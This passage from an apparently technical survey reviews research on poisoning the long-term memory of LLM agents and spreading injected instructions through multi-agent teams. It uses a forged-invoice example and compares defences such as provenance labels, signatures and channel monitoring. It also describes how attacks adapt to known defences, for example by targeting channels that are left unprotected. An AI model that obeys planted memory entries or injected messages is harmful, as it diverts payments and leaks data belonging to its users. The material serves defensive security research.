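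With a planted entry in memory, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tasks. They never chose it when there was no planted entry or when the entry was harmless. A stored instruction to change the order of steps broke a required safety sequence in 52.8% to 69.4% of tasks. The effect carried over to unrelated tasks and lasted beyond 30 rounds of interaction.

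The default system prompt made the attack easier because it instructed agents to prioritize stored preferences over the default guidelines. But removing that instruction lowered the success rate only to 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and Claude, and left Gemini at 100%. Hiding the planted entry among 100 harmless ones had a similarly small effect.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues then split the memory into one store for the developer's rules and another for user preferences. In another version, they also told the model to follow the developer's rules whenever the two conflicted. The table shows how often the agent still chose the risky tool.

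| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

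Two stores alone help little because the software copies entries from both into the same context at retrieval, and the model decides which to follow. The priority instruction works well in some cases, but the model may not follow it. With Claude, the attack succeeded in 2.8% of tasks under one framework and 58.3% under the other.

The split also doesn't record who supplied an entry, which is the most important fact about it. Following a stored tool preference is correct behaviour if the preference came from the agent's user, but a security failure if it came from an attacker. This design would put both preferences in the user store.

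### How a summary loses the label

Many agents summarise a session before saving it. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues added this step, the planted instruction reached long-term memory in only 61% to 64% of attempts, but every instruction that was saved still worked. Summarising offers some accidental protection, but it can also make an attacker's text look more trustworthy.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured this second effect by counting how often a summary presented outside material as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. On cases based on AgentDojo, this happened 95.8% to 100% of the time with six small open models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-14B. The prompt asked for helpful notes but did not ask the models to track sources, so the rates are probably higher than a careful developer would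 see. But better prompting can't make a note's wording reliable evidence of its origin, because an attacker can write "confirmed by the user" on a web page.

Their remedy is to store the origin separately from the text, in fields that the model cannot edit. Ordinary software then limits each claim *q* in a note by the least trusted source that supports it:

authority(*q*) ≤ min{authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ)}.

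This resembles Biba's low-water mark, but applied to individual claims rather than whole programs. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming a particular action, can raise the limit.

If one agent reads the forged invoice on the glove supplier's website and another makes a payment weeks later, the label has to persist until that payment.

| Stage | What happens | What the software must do |
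|---|---|---|
| Reading | The research worker opens the invoice | Label it untrusted and record the page |
| Summary | The worker reports that the supplier has a new account | Keep the label, although the worker chose the words |
| Saving | The orchestrator writes a note to shared memory | Attach the label and the page to the note |
| Retrieval | The office worker looks up the supplier to pay a genuine bill | Restore the label with the text |
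| Payment | The office worker proposes to pay the account in the note | Trace the number to the page and block the payment or ask a person |

The label is most at risk when text is summarised and saved. If the software labels text by which agent wrote it, the orchestrator's note will later be retrieved as the firm's own record. This would defeat even a rule that every account number must match the firm's records, if those records include notes written by agents. Checking the note at retrieval is too late, because by then it may not look suspicious. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a survey by Lin and colleagues, which likewise concludes that defences must start by recording where a memory came from when it is stored.

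Labelling single entries is also more practical than labelling sessions. If one web page made a whole session untrusted, the firm could not rely on a delivery address that a clerk dictated in the same session. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents that attaches trust labels to individual memory items. In their example, a reviewer agent on a software team reads a planted comment and archives a summary of it. A second agent later retrieves the summary as trusted and releases malicious code. AgentKernel is supposed to prevent this by keeping the comment's trust label on the summary, provided that its security layer monitors every input, memory access and tool call and the operator has set the right policies. The paper offers an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, but lists no experiment among its contributions.

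### What a memory may cause

In *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a label records who owns a piece of memory, which tasks may use it, where it came from and what it may justify. Ordinary software checks the label when text enters an agent's context, goes into storage, returns from storage or supplies a value for a tool call. Tool results and web pages get the lowest level of authority, so the model can read them but not act on them. Text that a model derives from several inputs gets the lowest level of those inputs.

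The rule treats the model as an input with the lowest authority, since injected text can steer what it writes. Every note a model writes therefore stays at that level until its owner approves it. In the glove example, the forged account number is retrieved with the note, but no payment can go to that account without approval.

Hu and colleagues say ClawMMU guarantees that untrusted content cannot gain the user's authority or trigger an external action. The guarantee assumes that the agent cannot bypass the checks and that someone has correctly marked which values in each tool call need them. They do not guarantee that notes are true, that secrets stay secret or that the model chooses the right action. The last exception matters for the attacks that Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested, because ClawMMU checks the values in a tool call but not the decision to make it. A stored preference could apparently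 still steer an agent towards a risky tool if all the values in the call were trusted.

Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no attack or utility figures. Hu and colleagues plan to measure how often owners would have to approve actions, which could decide whether the design is usable. For example, even an accurate note of what a clerk said would need approval before it could supply a delivery address.

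*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) presents and tests TMA-NM, a system based on a similar idea. The paper identifies three ways in which untrusted text can come to look trusted: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items appear to confirm one another. TMA-NM keeps the text's original label in all three cases. A value from an untrusted source can drive a payment or similar action only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm the value, or if the user authorises that exact action. Each authorisation covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once.

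Louck checked the rule with a program that explores every reachable state of a small model of the system. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item caused a consequential action without confirmation or authorisation. When Louck changed the model to judge items by their content or by an alterable record of how the agent derived them, the program found a sequence that broke the rule. He extends the positive result to any number of entries and sessions, but part of that argument is by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the system assigns each label correctly at the start, which it will not do if an attacker has taken over a trusted tool.

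The main experiment used eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Laundered attacks are those that used one of the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trust | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
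| Tracing derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CaMeL- or FIDES-style rules | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth row is no better than the first because Louck's version of these rules treats stored memory as clean. The row shows the effect of losing labels at the end of a session, so it is not evidence that the rules fail when labels persist. The last column qualifies his claim that TMA-NM preserves full legitimate utility, because someone must still confirm a genuine account number that appears only on a supplier's page. That is sensible for payments but would be tiresome for minor settings.

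A more informative test used Mem0, a memory product that rewrites text when saving it. TMA-NM kept the labels in a separate record, so the rewriting did not remove them. The attack success rate fell from 50.0% to zero, and the system allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as without a defence.

Neither guarantee yet covers the whole glove team. Louck excludes memory shared between agents, and Hu and colleagues list the placement of authority in multi-agent systems as an open problem. The label on the invoice has to stay attached through two messages and a save, so the team would also need something like multi-CaMeL's separate channel for untrusted values. TMA-NM also allows untrusted memories to influence an agent's answers as long as no consequential action follows. A clerk who asks for the supplier's account number could therefore receive the forged one and type it into the bank's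 website.

### Limiting the weight of one entry

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tries to protect answers as well, but does not judge where a signed entry's content came from. A server adds a cryptographic signature to every legitimate write, and retrieval ignores entries without one. Signatures cut the success rate of attacks that write entries directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. But they do not stop a logged-in user who plants a false entry, because the server signs it like any other. In the glove firm, the server would also sign the orchestrator's note about the forged invoice.

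A second component therefore limits the influence of any single entry. It retrieves *m* candidates, draws five at random and asks the model to answer from those five. It does this five times and returns an answer that received the most common verdict. With one planted entry among 20 candidates, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. If the attacker needs at least three of the five answers, the chance of success is at most

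Σᵢ₌₃⁵ C(5, *i*) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma measured a rate of 8.0% over 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The protection weakens quickly when the attacker plants more entries or the store is small.

| Planted entries | Candidates | Upper bound | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 40.2% | – |
| 3 | 20 | 68.4% | – |
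| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

MINJA plants many similar records, so a bound for one entry gives limited reassurance. However, Sharma tested a query-only attack in which the agent wrote the false entry, and the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%. On questions without an attack, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%.

The voting step has a more basic weakness. An LLM judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system counts the labels. Sharma's test scenarios specify a correct and a malicious answer, but a firm using the system in practice has no such answer key. If the judge could reliably recognise a malicious answer without one, the system could discard that answer instead of counting it. The bound also ignores ties, even though two malicious answers out of five can tie for first place when there are three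 possible labels.

### Following influence through a paraphrase

The cautious rule is to count everything in an LLM's context as a source of what it writes, but this tends to label too much. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It would help if software could determine which sources actually influenced a note.

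*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to trace an agent's actions back to their sources using the agent's logs. It first checks whether wording from a source reappears in a later action, such as an email or a payment. If the wording has changed, it compares meanings, using numerical representations of the whole source and of smaller pieces. If it still finds no match, it asks an LLM whether the agent would have taken the action had the source contained nothing relevant. This last step is meant to find cases where a page affected a decision but none of its text appears in the action. NeuroTaint also saves its record of sources between sessions, so it can connect a payment to a page the agent read weeks earlier.

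Cai and colleagues tested it with agents running GPT-4.1 mini on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action.

| Evidence needed to find the flow | Real flows | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A marker added to the source | 15 | 15 |
| Matching words | 45 | 45 |
| A matching piece of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Effect on a decision | 40 | 37 |

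NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 other scenarios. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or a delay between saving and retrieval. On Mem0, it found only seven of ten real flows. Its false alarms came mostly from texts on the same topic as the source or facts the model could have stated without the source.

If only one flow in 100 were real and the same error rates held, an 8% false-alarm rate would mean that about nine in ten alarms were false. The 8% figure may also be an underestimate. Cai and colleagues mention a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", and if those are the scenarios without a real flow, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms.

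FIDES did much worse on the same scenarios, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms, but the comparison is not entirely fair. FIDES is meant to block risky flows before they cause harm, so it treats a path from a source to an action as suspicious even if no text passed along it. It also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and may reflect a problem with the setup.

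NeuroTaint's recall (the share of intended flows it found) fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Cai and colleagues attribute this largely to the stronger model refusing to act on planted text, which left no flow to find. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how well NeuroTaint follows the paraphrases of newer models.

These results do not justify removing an untrusted label whenever NeuroTaint finds no influence, especially because the test included no adaptive attacks. NeuroTaint also runs after the agent has finished, when the money may already be gone. It is better suited to finding notes and actions that need review after an incident.

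### Private, shared and partitioned stores

Giving each user a separate memory store prevents one user from poisoning another's memory through MINJA. The glove firm could give each clerk a private store, so that a note from one clerk's job never reaches a colleague's job. But the note would still put the first clerk's later payments at risk.

Giving each agent a private store is less effective. The research worker's note would stay in that worker's store, but the worker also reports to the orchestrator, which can save the same claim in its own words. The agents would also lose the benefit of one another's earlier work. A shared store keeps that benefit but exposes every agent that retrieves the note.

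Partitioning a memory store is a compromise, and its value depends on how the store is divided. AgentSafe divides memory by security level, which helps with secrecy but doesn't show whether a supplier's account number is genuine. In Xu, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, rules and preferences were in different stores but still ended up in the same context. ClawMMU builds each context for one owner and one set of tasks, and keeps other memory out unless the owner explicitly allows two contexts to be combined. Combining them does not raise anyone's authority.

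For the glove team, the most useful way to partition memory is probably by who can write to it. The agents could share labelled notes on prices and delivery times, while account numbers stayed in a register that only the accounts department could change. Agents could read the register but could not turn a summary into an official record.

### What deletion and rollback can repair

Correcting an agent in conversation does not remove a planted entry from its long-term memory. In every setting that Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested, agents chose the risky tool again after a correction because later tasks retrieved the entry.

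Deleting that entry is better but may miss its descendants. By the time the firm discovers the forged invoice, agents may have copied the account number into a supplier profile, a monthly report and a note about payments. Old versions may also survive in search indexes and backups. ClawMMU deals with this by giving every source a revocation counter, which starts at zero and goes up when the owner revokes or corrects the source. Each derived note records the counters of all its sources. If *r*(*p*) is the recorded counter for source *p* and *c*(*p*) the current one, the note's label is valid only if

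*r*(*p*) = *c*(*p*) for every source *p*.

When the firm revokes the invoice, the invoice's counter rises from 0 to 1, and every note that recorded 0 becomes invalid. The firm does not have to find those notes first. The current counters are stored outside the backups, so restoring an old backup cannot make the notes valid again.

This method can also discard useful information. If a note draws on ten suppliers' pages, revoking one page invalidates the whole note, even if nine of its ten facts came from elsewhere. The invalidated note's text may also remain available. ClawMMU treats it as new untrusted content when an agent retrieves it, but it may still mislead a model that reads it.

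Rollback restores the whole store to an earlier date. It removes unidentified descendants of the bad entry, but also every good entry written after that date. It works only if the firm knows when the first bad entry arrived. If the forged invoice lay unused for six weeks, the firm would lose at least six weeks of notes. Replacing the signing key in SMSR is even cruder because it invalidates everything signed before the change.

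*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback for memory entries, because current defences typically check an entry only when an agent writes it. It also notes that tamper-evident storage can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful. The note about the forged invoice would pass such a check, because its false content has not changed since the orchestrator saved it.

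No published experiment appears to measure how much damage a rollback repairs or how much good memory it destroys. Of the seven earlier systems that Hu and colleagues compare with ClawMMU, only MemTX fully revokes derived memories, and it does not check the values in tool calls. Changing the memory store cannot recover a payment or recall an email, and Hu and colleagues leave actions taken before a revocation as an open problem. The firm would have to trace those actions from its logs and ask the bank to return the money.

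## How the communication topology affects spread

Labels and separate stores limit what planted text can do once it arrives. The topology determines which agents it can reach. Suppose the glove firm expands its team to five agents by adding a comparison worker, which ranks the suppliers' offers, and a drafting worker, which writes the letters. The research worker still reads the web pages, and only the office worker can open the firm's files and send email. The firm could connect the five in several ways:

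- In a chain, the research worker reports to the comparison worker, and the work then passes to the orchestrator, the drafting worker and finally the office worker.
- In a star, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each of the four workers, which cannot contact one another.
- In a tree, the orchestrator directs the comparison worker and the office worker, while the comparison worker directs the research worker and the drafting worker. Replies go back up the same branches.
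- In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose the research worker has read planted text, and each link passes it on with a probability of 0.5. In the chain, the chance of reaching an agent halves with each hand-off, so the average number of other agents affected is

0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94.

In the star, the text has to pass through the orchestrator to reach the other three workers, so it affects an average of 0.5 + 3 × 0.5² = 1.25 other agents. In the mesh, the research worker can reach all four other agents directly, so the average after one step is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If each newly affected agent then tries its own links once, the average rises to 3.41.

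| Topology | Other agents affected, on average | Chance that the text reaches the office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.94 | 6% |
| Tree | 1.13 | 13% |
| Star | 1.25 | 25% |
| Mesh, after one step | 2.00 | 50% |
| Mesh, until the spread stops | 3.41 | 85% |

The last column matters more to the firm, because only the office worker can send the order history to an attacker. The topologies rank in the same order for any transmission probability between 0 and 1. Spread also depends on where the text enters. If it enters a star through the orchestrator, perhaps from a note in long-term memory, it affects 2.0 other agents on average instead of 1.25.

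The model assumes that links work independently and that no agent corrects another. Independence is doubtful when all the agents run on the same LLM, because a text that fools one of them will probably fool the next. In the extreme case, a text fools either every agent or none, with equal probability. Every topology then gives the same average of 2.0, so rearranging the team does not reduce the average spread.

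*MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how far harmful instructions spread in teams of five agents by measuring the share of dialogues that turned harmful. The results partly fit the model. The chain had the lowest average, as the model predicts, but the hierarchical topology had a higher average than the complete mesh. The chain's advantage may be partly due to delay, because an agent in these teams stays inactive until a message reaches it.

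The effect of topology also depended on the model. It was large with Llama 3 70B and small with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen2.5-32B was highly vulnerable in every arrangement.

### Spreading an instruction and corrupting a result

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of attack and found that the chain was among the most vulnerable topologies and the mesh the least vulnerable. Its main scenario is a customer-service team that approves or denies refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. One agent talks to the customer, and others look up the order, check the policy, carry out the transaction and supervise. Each sees only the records its role requires.

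Li and colleagues intercepted the messages on one channel at a time and had an LLM replace their content with relevant but false information, while the rest of the team operated normally. They counted an attack as successful if the team got a case wrong that it had decided correctly without the attack. Across five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the success rate averaged about 35% in the chain and 10% in the mesh.

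The difference lies in what the attacker needs. To steal the order history, an instruction has to get through to the office worker only once, so every extra route helps the attacker. A false price has to survive comparison with whatever else the receiving agent knows, and extra routes may bring the correct price. Suppose an agent receives reports by several independent routes, each of which is corrupted with a probability of 0.2:

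| Routes | At least one report carries the planted instruction | Most reports give the false price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |

Extra routes protect against a false price only if they carry independent information. If five agents all repeat a price from the same supplier's page, their agreement doesn't show that the price is correct. Li and colleagues' results also depended on what the agents knew. In their debate scenario, where identical agents all receive the full question, average attack success was at most about 7% in every named topology. Those agents could work out the answer themselves, whereas the customer-service supervisor could not look up the order.

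The 10% figure for the mesh probably also understates the danger from a fooled agent. It is the success rate when an attacker corrupts one of the mesh's 20 channels, while in the chain the attacker corrupts one of four. In a mesh, a research worker that accepted a false price would send it to all four other agents. A later test is somewhat reassuring, because the mesh's rate was still only about 7% when the attacker corrupted three channels at once, but those were not necessarily the outgoing channels of a single agent.

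False claims can also gain credibility as agents repeat them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models this in teams of six agents, where an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender is confident and well connected. The worst cascades occurred in scale-free networks, in which a few agents have most of the links. Without a defence, their reproduction number was 1.21, and a value above 1 means that false claims keep spreading. This is weak evidence about topology because six agents are too few for a meaningful scale-free network. Jamshidi also reports the same value for an attack on the team's fact-checker, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

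### Ranking channels by the damage they can do

Even within one team, some channels are far more damaging than others. In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Their proposed method, MESA, is meant to identify such channels before any attack.

It combines eight measures of each channel. Six come from the communication graph. A channel gets a higher score if many of the shortest routes between agents run through it, or if the alternative routes are long or don't exist. It gets a lower score if the agents at its ends have many other connections. The remaining two come from trial runs on ordinary tasks. One removes the channel and records how much the team's accuracy falls. The other replaces the channel's messages with filler that contains no information.

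MESA ranks the team's channels on each measure, scales the ranks from 0 to 1 so that higher always means riskier, and takes the average:

score(*e*) = (*r*₁(*e*) + … + *r*₈(*e*)) / 8.

(A yes-or-no measure counts as 1 or 0.) If the glove firm uses a star, the research worker's and drafting worker's channels to the orchestrator occupy equivalent positions, so the graph measures cannot distinguish them. The trial runs can, because the team cannot choose a supplier without the research worker's prices but could probably manage with a standard letter in place of the drafting worker's.

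The table shows the share of successful customer-service attacks that entered through the selected channels. The tests covered three of the models and five topologies, leaving out the mesh.

| How the channels were selected | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph measures only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Random selection scores above 10% in the first column because the method rounds up to whole channels, and one channel is a quarter of those in a five-agent chain. The best possible result for that column is 39.6%, which requires knowing the attack outcomes in advance, and MESA comes fairly close to it. The graph measures alone are barely better than chance. Almost all of the improvement comes from the trial runs, so the firm can learn little from a diagram of the team about which channel to protect.

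The ranking is also much less useful when agents share information. In a software-engineering scenario where every agent had the full specification, MESA beat random selection by only 1.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then placed a detector on the selected channels. It withholds any message that the receiver's other evidence does not support. Other detectors, such as BlindGuard, could use the same ranking. Monitoring MESA's top 20% of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20% and 34.0% for all channels. The confidence intervals are wide, and those for MESA and random placement overlap. Even with every channel monitored, about two-thirds of attacks succeeded, so the detector limits protection more than its placement does.

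An attacker can also predict which channels a fixed ranking will protect. When an attacker knew which two channels were protected and corrupted three others, the attack success rate reached 97% in the worst case. In three sparse topologies, choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four cut the average success rate of informed attackers from 58.3% to 47.8%. That rate is still high, and it assumes that the attacker cannot find out which channels were chosen for each run.

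MESA's score measures potential damage but not how easily an outsider could reach the channel. The most damaging channels tended to be internal, with success rates of about 70% in the ring (a chain whose last agent reports back to the first). To use them, an attacker would need to control an internal agent or the messages themselves. Channels from the customer-facing agent and the database agent, which outsiders can influence more easily, had rates of 5% to 18%. False database reports did more damage than false customer messages because the other agents treated the reports as facts. The research worker's reports pose a similar risk in the glove firm.

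### Six team designs under the same attacks

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well topology predicts robustness. Its benchmark contains 1,356 test cases and covers six existing designs for agent teams. The attacks come through the inputs an agent receives, the profile that defines its role, or the messages between agents. Each attack aims to make the team do something else (hijacking), stop it completing its task (disruption) or extract secrets (exfiltration). Only one agent in the team is malicious.

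The table gives the results for programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

| Team design | Benign utility | Hijacking success | Disruption success | Exfiltration success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14.4% | 20.3% | 59.1% | 26.0% |
| AgentVerse | 57.8% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 80.5% |
| AutoGen | 51.1% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| Self Consistency | 52.8% | 95.0% | 76.9% | 80.0% |
| MetaGPT | 51.1% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |
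| LLM Debate | 54.4% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 80.2% |

CAMEL appears safest, but An and colleagues attribute this to its low task completion rate, which is only about one in seven even without an attack.

These designs differ in their roles and procedures as well as their topologies, so the table alone cannot isolate the effect of topology. Other results show more directly that attack success depends on more than topology. The attack in Hijacking LLM Debate succeeded in 100% of cases on programming tasks but only 16.9% on mathematics, with the same model and team design. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues kept the topology fixed and changed only the agents' role descriptions. An attack that almost always worked with one set of roles became largely ineffective with another.

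They conclude that topology alone is not enough to assess a team's robustness. Among the more complex designs, those with a critic, an agent that looks for faults in the others' work, were generally harder to attack. Harmful content spread less in CAMEL, whose critic communicates in only one direction, than in AgentVerse, whose critic exchanges many messages with the other agents. One-way communication is a plausible explanation, but it needs further testing because the comparison covers only two designs, which differ greatly in utility.

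### Defences that fail to transfer

An and colleagues also added six defences to three of the designs. The BERT detector is a small classifier for detecting injected text, Delimiter marks where outside text begins and ends, and Sandwich repeats the user's task after that text. AGrail uses an agent to check for unsafe behaviour. G-Safeguard analyses the communication graph and cuts the links of agents it flags as malicious. ACI-Sentinel, An and colleagues' own defence, uses an LLM to reduce each agent's output to the passages directly relevant to the user's question.

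The table shows the results for MetaGPT on programming tasks. The undefended rates differ from those above, so the defences should be compared only with the first row of this table.

| Defence | Benign utility | Hijacking success | Disruption success | Exfiltration success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| BERT detector | 25.6% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 60.7% |
| Delimiter | 18.9% | 67.2% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
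| Sandwich | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| AGrail | 6.7% | 11.7% | 96.9% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 42.9% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

Sandwich nearly eliminated hijacking and disruption here but made exfiltration more successful. An and colleagues explain that exfiltration attacks hide their goal inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task also reinforces the attack. Sandwich was less effective in other frameworks, reducing hijacking only from 92.8% to 79.7% in AutoGen and having no effect on disruption in AgentVerse.

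G-Safeguard relies most directly on topology. It assumes that all agents have the same profile and decide the answer by majority vote. MetaGPT's agents have different roles and pass work along a production line, so cutting off one agent can remove a step that no other agent performs. This may be why disruption became more successful and benign utility fell by almost half when G-Safeguard was applied to MetaGPT.

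An and colleagues say that ACI-Sentinel outperforms all the other defences, and it does in most of their results. In AgentVerse, however, it raised the success rate of disruption attacks from 60.4% to 73.8%. Adapting hijacking attacks to ACI-Sentinel also raised their success rate in AutoGen from 6.7% to 36.7%. Like AgentSys's declared fields, ACI-Sentinel is meant to pass on only what the task needs. But an LLM that reads the attacker's text decides what to keep, and its output is still free text.

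### Attacks adapted to the topology

A team can also look safe because the attack was designed for a single agent. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two existing attacks that had succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts. Both had a 0% success rate against teams built with Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL. The figures are not fully comparable, however, because success against a single agent could mean that it clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while a team had to perform a harmful action such as deleting a file.

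Liang and colleagues then adapted the planted text to each team's topology. The text entered through an agent that reads web pages or files, and the target was an agent that could run commands but had no direct contact with outsiders. Success rates rose to 40% to 78%, and to 42% to 78% for Magentic-One. With GPT-4o, the only model in both experiments, the adapted attacks on Magentic-One succeeded in 42% to 58% of attempts, compared with 16% to 18% for harmless diversions and 2% to 6% for harmful actions when the attacker had no information about the topology.

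The averages below cover the three frameworks and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1), and are calculated from the published rates.

| Topology | Harmless diversion | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

The star, tree and chain rank in the order that the simple model predicts, but the mesh does not rank first, as it should under that model. One reason may be that this mesh was not fully connected. The shortest route from the entry agent to the target passed through two other agents, whereas in the glove firm's mesh the research worker could message the office worker directly. The choice of LLM mattered slightly more than the topology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rates were about 16 points higher than GPT-4o's, while the gap between star and mesh was 12 to 13 points.

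In a further test on two existing applications, one for research and one for financial trading, the attack succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, with up to ten attempts to improve the planted text in each. In two of the three failures, the text ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed channel carried mostly numbers, which left little room for an instruction. These obstacles limited what could pass between agents without relying on a model to recognise an attack.

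Liang and colleagues also built a defence, T-Guard, which restricts what agents may do when it no longer treats them as trusted. With GPT-4o on Magentic-One, it reduced average attack success to 5.2%. T-Guard and the attack both use the same model of how planted text spreads, so this test probably favours the defence.

### What makes a topology safer

No topology is safest against every attack. In a chain, an injected instruction has few routes by which to spread, but later agents have little means of checking a false result. Agents in a mesh can catch a false result if they have independent information, but an injected instruction may have a direct route to the agent that can do the most damage. The measured differences between topologies depend on the model, the task and the agents' roles, so a published ranking may not hold for a firm's own team.

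The most dependable way to keep injected content from agents that can cause harm is to remove every route to them from agents that read untrusted text. Without a route, the content can't reach them, however persuasive it is. Indirect routes count too. A shared memory, for example, connects every agent that writes to it with every agent that reads from it. In a star network, workers exchange messages only with a central agent. If those workers all use the same memory, the network is closer to a mesh, in which agents exchange messages directly.

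The glove firm cannot remove every route to the office worker, because that agent needs to know which supplier to email. It can, however, deal with false prices and injected instructions separately. Two research workers could look up prices from different sources, without seeing each other's reports, and ordinary software could compare the results. The office worker would then receive only the chosen supplier's number on the approved list. The second lookup helps catch a false price, and sending only the supplier's number leaves a single narrow route to the agent that can send email.

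## What can be layered when the topology is fixed

The plan with two research workers requires the glove firm to add an agent, remove links and rewrite the orchestrator's job. Many firms that use an agent team cannot make these changes. The team's designers usually set the workflow at the start to suit the work, without considering planted text. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that research on arranging agent teams has mainly aimed to improve task performance and efficiency, for instance by removing redundant links to save tokens. Some programs design a topology automatically, but these can also fix it early. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), G-Designer draws the links from the task and the agents' profiles before the agents start to communicate, and AgentPrune learns which links matter and prunes the rest once.

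The agents' roles also depend on particular exchanges. Liang and colleagues describe the central agent of a star as collecting and redistributing all the team's data, so it could not do its job without the workers' replies. Similarly, a reviewer has to be able to send comments back to the writer. The software framework may impose further links. For example, AutoGen's Round-Robin team gives its agents turns in a fixed order, and agents in some other teams exchange information through a shared message pool.

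Finally, the firm may not own all the agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed teams, which run under one control plane, from open ones, in which agents from different developers work together. If the orchestrator asks a freight company's agent for a delivery price, the glove firm can refuse the answer but cannot change what that agent reads or which other agents it consults. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) treats such outside agents as black boxes that expose only a natural-language interface to the client.

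### Why all agents on a loop share one level

Suppose the firm leaves every link in place and tries to give its agents integrity levels. Under Biba's strict rule, information may pass from agent i to agent j only if ω(i) ≥ ω(j). Levels can therefore stay the same or fall along a link, but they cannot rise. This alone determines how many levels a team can have. Take any loop of links that returns to the agent where it started:

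v₁ → v₂ → … → vₖ → v₁.

Applying the rule to each link gives

ω(v₁) ≥ ω(v₂) ≥ … ≥ ω(vₖ) ≥ ω(v₁).

The levels around the loop start and end with the same number and never rise, so they must all be equal. The same argument works for secrecy, where the levels never fall. AgentSafe requires two agents to share a level before they can exchange messages in both directions, which is the shortest case, a loop of two.

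The largest possible number of levels is the number of groups, where two agents are in the same group if information can travel from each to the other by any route. Every member of a group must have the same level. The links between groups cannot form a loop, because a loop would merge the groups it connects. The firm can therefore arrange the groups so that every link between them points downwards, and give each group its own level.

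| Team of five agents | Groups | Levels | Checks needed for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline without replies | Each agent alone | 5 | 0 |
| Pipeline with feedback from the fifth agent to the fourth | First; second; third; fourth and fifth | 4 | 1 |
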